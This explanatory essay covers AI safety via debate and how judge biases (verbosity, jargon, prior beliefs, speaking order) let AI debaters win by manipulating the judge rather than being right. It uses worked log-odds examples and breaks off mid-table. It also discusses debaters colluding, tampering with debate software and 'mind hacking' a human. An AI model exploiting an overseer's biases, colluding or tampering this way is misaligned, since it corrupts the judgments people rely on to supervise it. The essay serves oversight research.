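# Judge biases in AI debate: those both sides can use and those that favor one answer

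## How debate rewards its debaters and how a judge can err

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors and tricks, and the hope is that this lets the judge catch problems they could not find alone. Whether it works depends partly on the kinds of errors the judge makes, since both debaters can exploit some of them, while others favor one answer before the debate begins.

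The proposal addresses a problem of supervision. Developers already train language models on human judgments. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. This works as long as people can recognize a good answer. For example, a person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether the robot has done one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any unaided person to find. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short account for general readers, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

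Another AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might be false too, and then somebody has to criticize it. Debate lets this continue until the dispute comes down to a point the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong players play on from that position and see who has the higher score at the end.

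### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss. A game with this property is zero-sum.

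Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's task stays small because the debaters follow the single line of argument they think will decide the question, rather than listing all the merits of both places.

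During training, copies of one AI system repeatedly play both debaters, and the judge's verdicts determine their reward. After training, a user can take the answer from the second step and skip the debate. The judge's influence therefore comes mostly through what the debaters learned to do to win.

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But the debaters are rewarded according to the verdict the judge actually gives, even if it is mistaken, so the reward depends on truth only indirectly. That link rests on a further claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues expect the debaters to argue honestly at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

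In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on an AI judge's verdicts.) A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same because each vote one side gains is a vote the other loses.

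### Who chooses the answers

The second step can follow either of two rules. Under free choice of answer, each debater picks its own answer, possibly the same one as its opponent. Under assigned sides, the organizers tell each debater which answer to defend.

Irving and colleagues intended debaters to choose which answer to defend. They saw this as an advantage because a debater who isn't told to defend a falsehood isn't directly trained to deceive. In their own experiment, however, they assigned one debater to defend the true digit and the other a false one. The debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. Experimenters assign answers because testing whether honesty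 beats lying requires someone to lie, and human debaters in particular may both prefer to tell the truth.

Most later experiments have also assigned sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people, many from a university debate team, and randomly assigned them the right or wrong answer to a question about a story the judge had not read. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single debater argues for one answer without an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. They had each model argue both answers when comparing the models' persuasiveness, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

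Several experiments fall between the two rules. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater argues for the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the opponent has to argue for the other answer. The paper leaves to future work a version in which both debaters choose and may agree. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also lets one model choose its side, on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by letting a critic agree with the answer it reviews, but both participants can win, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

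In the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose their answers freely under a zero-sum reward, but none of these experiments uses that setup. The difference matters for judge bias because a debater who can choose an answer may pick the one the judge already likes.

### Three kinds of bias

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Occasional random mistakes give a debater little to exploit, but a bias pushes verdicts in a predictable direction, so debaters can learn to exploit it during training.

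A **style bias** is a tendency to reward a way of arguing regardless of the argument's content. A car owner has a style bias if they trust a mechanic who uses technical vocabulary over one who gives the same diagnosis in plain words. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines two style biases. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor longer arguments even when the extra length adds no quality, and pro-jargon bias is a tendency to treat specialized language as a sign of expertise. Style is hard to separate from substance in practice. To make one side's argument longer, Liu and colleagues had to add a supporting reason, so a person swayed by the longer speech might have been responding to the reason as well as the length.

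An **answer bias** is a tendency to favor a particular answer regardless of the quality of the arguments. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025) points out that evaluators seldom come to a question without some belief about its likely answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around such beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One of their examples is a person who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed. When asked about American policy toward supersonic aviation in the 1970s, this person will lean toward the claim that the policy concerned exploratory research and away from the true claim that it restrained an existing market.

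A judge's prior belief in an answer is a bias only to the extent that the judge lacks good grounds for it. A judge with good grounds is using evidence from outside the debate, and should keep using it. This makes the bias hard to measure. In the 2025 experiments of Carro and colleagues, an AI judge reviewed each question many times with different debaters on each side, and in simultaneous debates about 84.5% of its verdicts on a typical question went to the same position. The researchers suspect the judge's prior beliefs, but one position may have had the better arguments, and questions of opinion have no answer key that could settle which explanation is right.

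An **order or role bias** is a tendency to favor whoever speaks first or last, or whoever plays a given part, such as critic. The same 2025 experiments included sequential debates, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying. The judge favored the second speaker by a statistically significant margin in five of the six pairings of models. Part of this may be a real advantage, since nobody gets to answer the last speech. Khan and colleagues isolated the judge's bias by showing the same debate twice with the debaters' order swapped. If the verdict follows the position on the page, the arguments can't be the cause. Order bias need not make judges less accurate overall. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, judges often preferred the answer in one position, and more so in debate than under other procedures, but showing them both orders made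 no significant difference to their average accuracy.

How much debaters can exploit a judge's bias depends on the kind of bias. A debater can adopt a style the judge favors in the middle of an argument. It can argue for the favored answer only where the rules let it choose, and it cannot choose its place in the speaking order.

### A simple model of the verdict

A small formula helps to keep these influences apart. It is an illustration and not a measured law of judging. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an outcome, because on that scale separate influences can simply add up. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, 2 about 88%, and −1 about 27%. For a debate in which debater A defends answer A and debater B defends answer B:

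*log-odds that the judge picks A = evidence for A + answer bias toward A + A's gain from style − B's gain from style*

The evidence term is positive when the arguments and facts, as the judge understands them by the end of the debate, favor A, and negative when they favor B. If the total is L, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose that B is right and the evidence comes to −1. On the evidence alone, the judge would pick A only 27% of the time. Now let the judge lean toward answer A by 1, and let A gain 0.8 from confident jargon while B, who writes more plainly, gains 0.3:

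*−1 + 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5*

Log-odds of 0.5 give A a 62% chance. The wrong answer has become the likelier winner, although the evidence has not changed.

Formulas like this are standard for modeling how people or machines choose between two things. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their strengths. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French website where users vote between two chatbot answers, adds differences in the answers' presentation to such a model. The Elo ratings that Khan and colleagues computed for their debaters use the same idea with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points.

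In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each judged a debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, only one side used a rhetorical trick. The researchers fitted an equation with a baseline, plus a fixed amount if side A used the trick, or minus that amount if side B did. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, which corresponds to a style gain of about 0.35 if the judges were otherwise evenly split. The baseline combines everything else that drew people toward side A, including the evidence and the fact that side A always spoke first, so the fit gives no separate figure for answer bias.

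An order or role bias adds one more term, positive when A has the favored position and negative when B has it. Swapping the order and averaging does not completely remove its effect. If the evidence is +1 for A and the judge leans by 2 toward whoever speaks first, A wins 95% of the time when speaking first and 27% when speaking second. The average is 61%, compared with 73% from the evidence alone. Neither debater has an unfair advantage over the two rounds, but the judge has become less responsive to the evidence. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems from judges' comparisons, corrects for this effect, which makes a judge with position bias look insensitive to quality.

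Real verdicts will not be a simple sum of these terms. Jargon may sway the judge a great deal when the evidence is close but not at all when it is overwhelming. Under a word limit, a debater who uses words on style has fewer left for evidence. The terms also change during the debate. A good rebuttal changes how the judge sees the evidence, and a debater may copy the opponent's style or use flagging, which means telling the judge that the opponent is using a trick. Both debaters will try to change whichever terms they can. Which biases does their competition remove, so that the evidence decides the verdict, and which remain?

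## The case that an opponent will expose manipulation

On the optimistic view, a debater who exploits the judge gives the opponent a way to win, because the opponent can point out the trick. This view goes back to Irving and colleagues, who base it on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They call the claim empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others, but they also give reasons to expect it to hold.

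### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Suppose Alice must say how many primes there are below a million. The judge can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count. Alice gives a false total. The rules then require her to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two don't add up to her total, the judge sees the error. If they do, at least one of them is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way. She has to give a new false count each round, and after about twenty rounds the dispute is about a single number, so the judge can catch the last false count by testing it. If all her counts had been correct, Bob would have had no false count to identify.

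The example works only if the judge never gets the final test wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes judges are limited but make no errors, which leaves out bias.

They also describe a game in ordinary language. Two players see a picture that the judge can't see. One says truthfully that it shows a cat, and the other has to claim it shows a dog. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass would show more green just above or below that spot, so the liar needs another story. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), that result may not carry over to AI, because people find it hard to lie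 quickly and fluently, and a machine may not.

The rules also favor the critic. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Under the 2018 proposal, exposing one flaw is enough, so a debater who makes ten points, one of them misleading, can lose because of that one. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

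### The equilibrium they hope for

Irving and colleagues hope for an honest equilibrium, in which each debater tries to tell the truth as convincingly as it can and looks for details or counterarguments that the other missed. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium and stay near it.

Exposing manipulation requires opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Training copies of one system against each other meets this requirement. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns. Bob would then easily discover an intentional lie, although he might still struggle to prove it to the judge.

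Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, put part of this argument into mathematics. In their simplest model the debaters reveal facts to a judge who can check one of them. The model leaves out lies about these facts, on the grounds that a lie isn't worth telling if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test and penalize it. Each debater answers the question with a number between 0 and 1, and its reward depends on where the judge's belief ends up:

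*A's reward = distance from the judge's belief to B's answer − distance from the judge's belief to A's answer*

B's reward is the negative of A's. Suppose A answers 0.8 and B answers 0.3. If the judge ends at 0.5, A receives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If a further fact moves the judge to 0.6, A receives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so A wants the judge to hear that fact and B does not. Kovařík and Carey show that any shift in the judge's belief either helps one debater and hurts the other or makes no difference to either. However, their judge draws the correct conclusion from every fact, so their model does not include rhetorical tricks.

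### From lies to manipulation

Irving and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attempts to manipulate the judge, starting with an extreme case, a "mind hack", in which an AI system talks a person into doing something dangerous. They doubt that one short sentence could do this. If the rules keep statements short, Alice needs several, and Bob, who speaks in between, "can win by pointing out the malicious attempt." They say the same of an attempt to tamper with the debate software so that both debaters win forever. But here Bob has a reason to report the tampering only while he can still lose.

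The argument also applies to ordinary biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists pointing out the judge's biases among the things a debater may do to win. Its example is a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving imagined a debater telling someone judging such a résumé, "Maybe you're being racist here." The people making the decision might never have asked themselves that, but a debater who gains from the question will raise it.

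To strengthen the incentive, Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge to punish misleading behavior once the other player reveals it, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered. Being convincing should then depend on finding subtle arguments and counterpoints instead of on what they call "misleading salesmanship".

### What a warning is worth

A debater has the strongest incentive to flag a trick when only their opponent can use it. They can't copy the trick, so they must either outweigh it with evidence or warn the judge.

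Suppose B is right and the evidence gives A log-odds of −1. A has a trick that adds 1.0 to A's log-odds and that B can't use. Flagging the trick removes 60% of its effect, but the warning takes up words B could have used for evidence, which loses B 0.2. B therefore gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by flagging the trick, and does so.

| What happens | Log-odds for A | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A argues without the trick | −1.0 | 27% |
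| A uses the trick and B ignores it | 0.0 | 50% |
| A uses the trick and B flags it | −0.4 | 40% |
| B flags it and the judge also penalizes A by 1.0 | −1.4 | 20% |

In general, a debater gains by flagging a trick if the trick's value, multiplied by the share of it that flagging removes, exceeds what the debater loses by using words on the flag. Under the assumptions here, B would let any trick worth less than about 0.33 pass. Small tricks may therefore survive because the opponent gains nothing by flagging them.

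The table also shows that a warning alone doesn't deter A, who wins 40% of the time after B flags the trick, compared with 27% for arguing plainly. The warning leaves A with an advantage of 0.4 from the trick, and B has given up 0.2 in evidence. The instruction to punish therefore matters, because with these numbers A does better to drop the trick only if the judge's penalty is more than 0.6.

A penalty also gives B a reason to make false accusations, so the judge must be able to check them. If B says that A's second argument depends on using a word in two senses, the judge can reread the argument. The judge can't check an accusation about hidden motives this way. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that anyone can make such an accusation about anyone, and that it becomes useful in a debate only if researchers find ways to read a system's internal reasoning.

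### What the argument assumes

B gains 0.4 only if B notices the trick, the judge can act on the warning, and removing the trick moves the verdict toward B.

Using equally strong copies makes B more likely to notice, but doesn't guarantee it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, discuss obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. In the classic form of debate, a debater who can't identify the flaw loses. Obfuscated arguments are therefore an exception to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, and Buhl and colleagues want to change the rules of debate to deal with them.

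B may also fail to notice what the judge is thinking. OpenAI researchers once held an informal debate about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never realized this and so never corrected it, and the layperson picked the liar. In a second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions. Irving said in the interview that telling debaters more about the judge makes them stronger but may also show them how to attack the judge. His interviewer suggested that the opponent would point out any such attack. Irving replied that how to balance the two was an open question.

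Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges can act on a warning by having a critic review a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems before a weaker model judged them. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was more accurate with the critic than under consultancy. It accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge summarized its objections as testimony instead of checking them as claims. Because both problems occurred together, the results don't show which mattered more.

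These critics pointed out errors in code and logic, where an objection can include an input that makes the program fail. A judge who is told that jargon has impressed them has no such test and must somehow discount their own reaction. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people can do this. When they added a trick, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed it out.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias could produce unbiased debates. A judge who is happy with the bias could produce debates even more biased than their unaided judgment. The paper suggests, only as an intuition, that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. It leaves open which side people are on.

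The disputed assumption is that removing the trick moves the verdict toward the debater who flags it. This holds by construction in the worked example, because only A gains from the trick. It is less obvious when B uses the same trick, since the warning may hurt B's case as much as A's. It can fail when both debaters have chosen the answer the judge already likes, because neither gains by weakening that preference.

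### Unease about training systems to convince

Irving and colleagues admitted that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training them to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply in advance. Debaters rewarded together might also collude on consistent but false statements. They concluded that the game has to stay adversarial, because it relies on one debater pointing out the flaws in the other's arguments.

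Irving and colleagues also worried about what happens after training succeeds. Debate is safer if debaters stay honest throughout and if it can correct a sudden lapse. But debaters who have been honest for a long time get no practice at exposing lies and may forget how, so one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to. If only winning counts, even a well-trained debater has little to lose by trying a misleading argument when it is behind, so Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge award graded scores.

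In the 2019 interview, Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern, and later work by proponents also emphasizes them. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, still want a game in which honesty is the equilibrium. They expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. They rank good human judgment among the hardest parts of the plan and don't think current techniques can support a strong argument that a system trained this way is safe.

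One of their suggestions is to let debaters block the kinds of claims on which people are likely to be wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* develops a related rule that lets the opponent overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, so that an argument wins only if it can survive some mistakes by the judge. Both ideas give the opponent more power than just warning the judge would. Kenton and colleagues, who have trained models through debate, regard hacking the judge as the default outcome with current models and rules unless developers limit what the players can do.

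## The case that biases open to both sides cancel out

A debater whose opponent is using a trick can warn the judge, but can often copy the trick instead. If one debater gains votes by sounding technical, the other can sound technical too, and if both impress the judge equally, neither gains an advantage. On this view, debate can work despite a shared bias, meaning one that both debaters can exploit, as long as they exploit it equally.

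### How equal tricks subtract to zero

In the formula for the verdict, only the difference between the two debaters' gains from style matters. Suppose again that B is right, that the evidence gives A log-odds of −1, and that a trick is worth 1.0 to whoever uses it. If both use it, the total is

*−1 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −1*

and A wins 27% of the time, as if neither had used the trick. If B alone held back, A's chance would rise to 50%, so B has a strong reason to join in. The strength of the judge's bias makes no difference. If the trick were worth 3.0 to each side, the total would still be −1.

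The same reasoning covers any number of tricks. A debater decides whether to use a trick by comparing what it gains with the evidence it crowds out. Because the terms add, the opponent's choices don't change this comparison. A trick that gains 0.5 and crowds out evidence worth 0.1 is worth 0.4 to either debater, whether or not the other uses it, so both use it. Some tricks, such as length, come in degrees. Each debater then keeps padding until another sentence would crowd out evidence worth as much as the sentence gains, and both stop at the same point. This is an equilibrium because a debater who departs from it alone loses votes.

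Training copies of one system against each other makes it plausible that both debaters can exploit the judge's biases equally well. Irving and colleagues proposed this training to match the debaters in strength, but it also means that whatever one copy learns about impressing the judge, the other learns too.

Equal skill isn't enough to show that these biases cancel out. If two debaters have equally good cases and the same tricks, and neither has the better place in the speaking order, a judge who doesn't favor either answer is equally likely to choose each one, however style and evidence interact. Cancellation also requires that a debater with the better case keep the full advantage it gives them.

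### What has to be equal

For the better case to keep its whole lead, four conditions must hold:

1. Both debaters can use the same tricks.
2. A trick gains as much for one debater as for the other.
3. Using it costs both debaters the same amount of evidence.
4. The gains from style add to the effect of the evidence without weakening it.

Copies of one system have the same skills but different positions in the debate. The last speaker can use a trick that the opponent has no chance to use in reply. Some appeals also suit only one answer. For example, a debater arguing against a medical treatment can describe a patient who suffered from it, while the opponent may have no comparable example because a patient who stays healthy makes a less compelling story.

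Even when both debaters can use a trick, it may work better for one of them. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) reviews research on framing, which includes presenting an issue so that people attend to some considerations more than others. In one of Druckman's experiments, people read a news story about the Ku Klux Klan asking to hold a rally. The story stressed either free speech or public safety. When it came from the *New York Times*, average tolerance for the rally was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with the free speech version and 2.56 with the public safety version. When it came from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, the averages were 3.29 and 3.35, so the emphasis made almost no difference. Each group had only 17 or 18 readers, and the contrast between the two newspapers was of borderline statistical significance. Two copies of an AI system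 start without reputations, but a judge who catches one of them in an early mistake may trust its later rhetoric less.

The gains also have to be equal in each debate, not just on average. Suppose the trick favors A by 1.0 in half of all debates and B by 1.0 in the other half. With evidence of −1, A wins 50% of the first half and 12% of the second, for an average of 31%, compared with 27% on the evidence alone. Neither side benefits over many debates between equally good cases, but the wrong answer wins more often than it should.

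Equal cost is harder to meet than it looks, because the debater with the better case has more evidence to lose. Suppose that B could make a case worth 2.5 and A a case worth 1.5, which gives the familiar total of −1. If each spends a fifth of their words on a trick and loses a fifth of their case, B loses 0.5 and A only 0.3. The total becomes

*1.2 − 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.8*

and A's chance rises to 31%. The two style terms still cancel, but the evidence has shifted toward A. A weaker trick that gains only 0.4 would not even be used equally: it costs B more than it gains, so B leaves it alone, while A comes out 0.1 ahead by using it. Both debaters could use this trick, but only the one with the weaker case would.

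Finally, style can obscure the evidence. If both debaters write in dense jargon, the judge may be equally impressed by both but understand neither. Suppose this halves the weight of the evidence, from −1 to −0.5. A then wins 38% of the time, even though both debaters gain equally from jargon. An experimenter who checked only whether jargon favored one side would find no problem.

### Whether anyone flags a shared trick

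The derivation does not require anyone to tell the judge about the trick. Debaters who use the trick themselves might never expose it, because doing so could damage their own case, but this depends on what the judge does with the warning.

Suppose both debaters use the trick worth 1.0. As before, a warning removes 60% of a trick's effect and takes up words that B could have used for evidence worth 0.2. If B warns the judge that technical vocabulary is not evidence, the judge may apply the warning to both debaters. Each then loses 0.6, so the trick still gives neither an advantage, but B has given up evidence worth 0.2 and would have done better without the warning.

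If the judge discounts only A's vocabulary, B gains 0.6 and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.4. B would gain the same amount from a warning if only A had the trick. B's own use of the trick doesn't deter B from warning the judge, because B's vocabulary keeps its full effect.

B could also give up the trick and then flag it, which at least looks more consistent. But B loses 1.0 by giving up the trick. The warning takes 0.6 back from A and loses B another 0.2, so B ends up 0.6 worse off than if both had kept using the trick silently. B gains only if the judge also penalizes A by more than 0.6.

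| What B does | How the judge responds | Change for B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the trick and says nothing | Rewards both debaters for it | 0 | 27% |
| Uses the trick and flags it | Discounts it for both | −0.2 | 31% |
| Uses the trick and flags it | Discounts it only for A | +0.4 | 20% |
| Gives up the trick and flags it | Discounts it for A | −0.6 | 40% |
| Gives up the trick and flags it | Discounts it for A and penalizes A by 1.0 | +0.4 | 20% |

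So the claim that neither side flags a shared trick holds only for warnings that weaken the trick about equally for both sides. Many warnings will weaken it for both, but by different amounts. If the trick is worth 1.0 and giving the warning loses B 0.2, B gains when the judge's discount for A exceeds the discount for B by more than 20 percentage points. For example, if the judge takes 60% off the effect of A's vocabulary, B should give the warning as long as the judge takes less than 40% off the effect of B's.

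How a judge divides the discount between the debaters probably depends on how specific the warning is. "A's third paragraph uses a statistical term that has no bearing on the question" gives the judge a reason to distrust that paragraph but no reason to distrust B's. "Don't let long words impress you" applies to any debater who uses long words. Debaters should therefore prefer specific accusations to general lessons about the judge's weaknesses. This makes the debate less likely to make the judge wiser, because general lessons are more useful on other questions.

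A debater can also answer a specific accusation with one of their own. After B flags A's vocabulary, A can give up 0.2 to flag B's and recover 0.6. If both issue such warnings, each trick keeps 0.4 of its effect, each debater has given up the same amount, and A's chance is back at 27%. Neither gains from this exchange, but staying silent is risky because a debater who does so while the other issues a warning loses 0.4. Speaking order matters here as well, since the other debater can't reply to a warning in the last speech.

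This exchange may still help the judge. Suppose the trick works slightly better for A, giving A a boost of 1.2 and B a boost of 1.0. Without warnings, most of the effect cancels out, but A keeps an undeserved lead of 0.2. If the warnings lead the judge to discount both uses by 60%, that lead shrinks to 0.08.

A larger imbalance can make even an evenhanded warning worthwhile. If the trick gives A 1.5 and B 1.0, a warning that removes 60% from both takes 0.9 from A and 0.6 from B. B gains 0.3 relative to A, loses 0.2 by giving the warning, and ends up 0.1 better off. The debater who benefits less from a trick has a reason to flag it only when the difference between the two gains is more than about 0.33, the same threshold as for a trick only A could use.

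A large enough penalty from the judge can stop both debaters from using the trick. If a debater who argues plainly can expose an opponent who uses the trick, and the judge then penalizes that opponent by more than 0.6, each debater does best to avoid the trick and to flag it if the other uses it. With a smaller penalty, both do best to use it. The threshold is 0.6 because that is the lead, before the penalty, that a debater using the trick keeps over a plain-speaking opponent who flags it. This assumes that the judge can tell who is using the trick. If the judge penalizes both debaters after every accusation, neither has a reason to stop.

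### Why competing firms keep quiet about hidden fees

Economists have studied a similar silence among firms. In a British government survey, about half of the respondents did not know what their own bank charged for common services. A bank that hides its overdraft fees seems to give its competitors an easy way to win customers by publicizing those fees. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competitors may not tell customers about hidden fees even when advertising costs nothing.

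Their main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but each later spends $20 on things like parking, phone calls and room service, which in this example cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes Hilton to advertise the room for $80, and with the extras it breaks even. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with all the extras included, and considers warning Hilton's guests about the hidden charges.

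A guest who hears the warning can still book Hilton's $80 room, bring a cell phone and take a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, Hilton effectively costs her $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100. She now gets a better deal from Hilton, and Transparent gains no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The effect depends on guests being able to avoid the extras cheaply. If they couldn't, an informed guest would pay $100 at either hotel, and Hilton would lose its advantage.

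A warning about a trick available to both debaters can fail in much the same way. The judge learns something useful, but the debater who gave the warning wins no votes for it. The parallel suggests that competition alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct a mistake, even when correcting it would be easy.

The analogy fails because Transparent doesn't gain what Hilton loses. Once the guest avoids the extras, Hilton receives $80 for a room that costs $100, so it loses $20. The guest saves $10 of that overall, and the other $10 is offset by the inconvenience of avoiding the extras. If the hotels were playing a zero-sum game, Transparent would gain the full $20 and would issue the warning at once.

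Gabaix and Laibson describe educating a customer as "bad for both firms", but nothing in a zero-sum debate can be bad for both debaters. If flagging a shared trick lowers B's payoff by 0.2, it raises A's by 0.2. Hotels keep quiet about a practice that only one of them uses, whereas a debater would expose a valuable trick that only the opponent had. When only one debater can use a trick, the comparison with hidden fees therefore makes debate look worse than it is. When both can use it, they will both stay silent only if a warning would weaken their cases about equally.

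Irving and colleagues note that even if debaters remember past debates, optimal play doesn't change when the game is zero-sum. Firms that meet year after year might settle into a truce in which none of them exposes the others, but a truce has to benefit both sides, and in a zero-sum debate one debater's gain is the other's loss. This protection disappears under reward rules that let both participants win, such as the one Elasky and colleagues used for their critics, because both may then prefer that the judge stay impressed.

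Customers can also protect themselves without a warning. According to Gabaix and Laibson, firms would reveal their fees if every customer assumed that a hidden price was high, because hiding it would then drive customers away. Likewise, a judge who assumed that both debaters were using jargon to impress could discount it from the start. The debaters' silence about the jargon matters most when the judge doesn't think to question it, like the hotel guest who doesn't think to ask about fees.

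### What happens when people hear both sides

Political scientists have run experiments that resemble this situation, because politicians also compete to present the same issue in different ways. In most framing experiments, each person hears only one side's presentation, but Sniderman and Theriault (2004) gave some people both.

They ran two experiments within a national survey. Druckman describes the experiments from an earlier version of their work. One presented government spending on the poor either as a way for poor people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. The other presented a public rally by an extremist group either as a matter of free speech or as a risk of violence. Some participants received one of the two frames and others received both.

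People who received only the free speech frame generally supported the rally, and those who received only the violence frame generally opposed it. Among those who received both, the framing effect disappeared. They relied on principles they already held, so that people who generally put freedom before order supported the rally. Hearing the opposite frame was enough to remove the effect, even though nobody had warned them about framing or argued with either statement.

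This is the best evidence from human judgment that opposing rhetoric can cancel out, but it supports only part of the argument. Free speech and public safety are both real reasons for a view about a rally, so participants who heard both frames were partly weighing substance. Druckman distinguishes this kind of framing from the kind that changes the wording but not the information, such as describing the result of an economic program as 95% employment or 5% unemployment. The second kind is closer to pure style, and Sniderman and Theriault did not test it.

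Druckman also asks how often people in real politics receive both frames in equal quantity, as these participants did. Journalists repeat some frames more than others, and a frame may have an advantage because the Supreme Court used it in an opinion. A debate with equal turns and word limits removes this problem, but it doesn't ensure that the two sides' rhetoric is equally effective, which seems to matter more. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing frames about urban growth and an extremist group's right to rally on adults and students. The effects depended more on the quality of the frames than on how often people encountered them, and competition altered the effects without eliminating them. Frames therefore cancel out when they are well matched, and equal speaking time is not enough to make that happen.

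It is also unclear how the participants in the Sniderman and Theriault experiments arrived at their answers. They may have been swayed by both frames and ended up in the middle, as the formula assumes. Or they may have noticed that the statements conflicted, set both aside and consulted their principles. The two processes lead to the same result in a survey but not in a debate, where a judge who sets aside both speeches loses the evidence in them along with the rhetoric.

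Another experiment by Druckman shows what can influence people's choices when presentation no longer does. Students chose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 68% of students chose the certain program. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, only 24% did.

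Druckman then replaced the neutral labels, "Program A" and "Program B", with the names of the two main American parties. He had asked the students about their party loyalties roughly three weeks earlier.

| Label on the certain program | Chose it when told of lives saved | Chose it when told of deaths | Effect of the wording |
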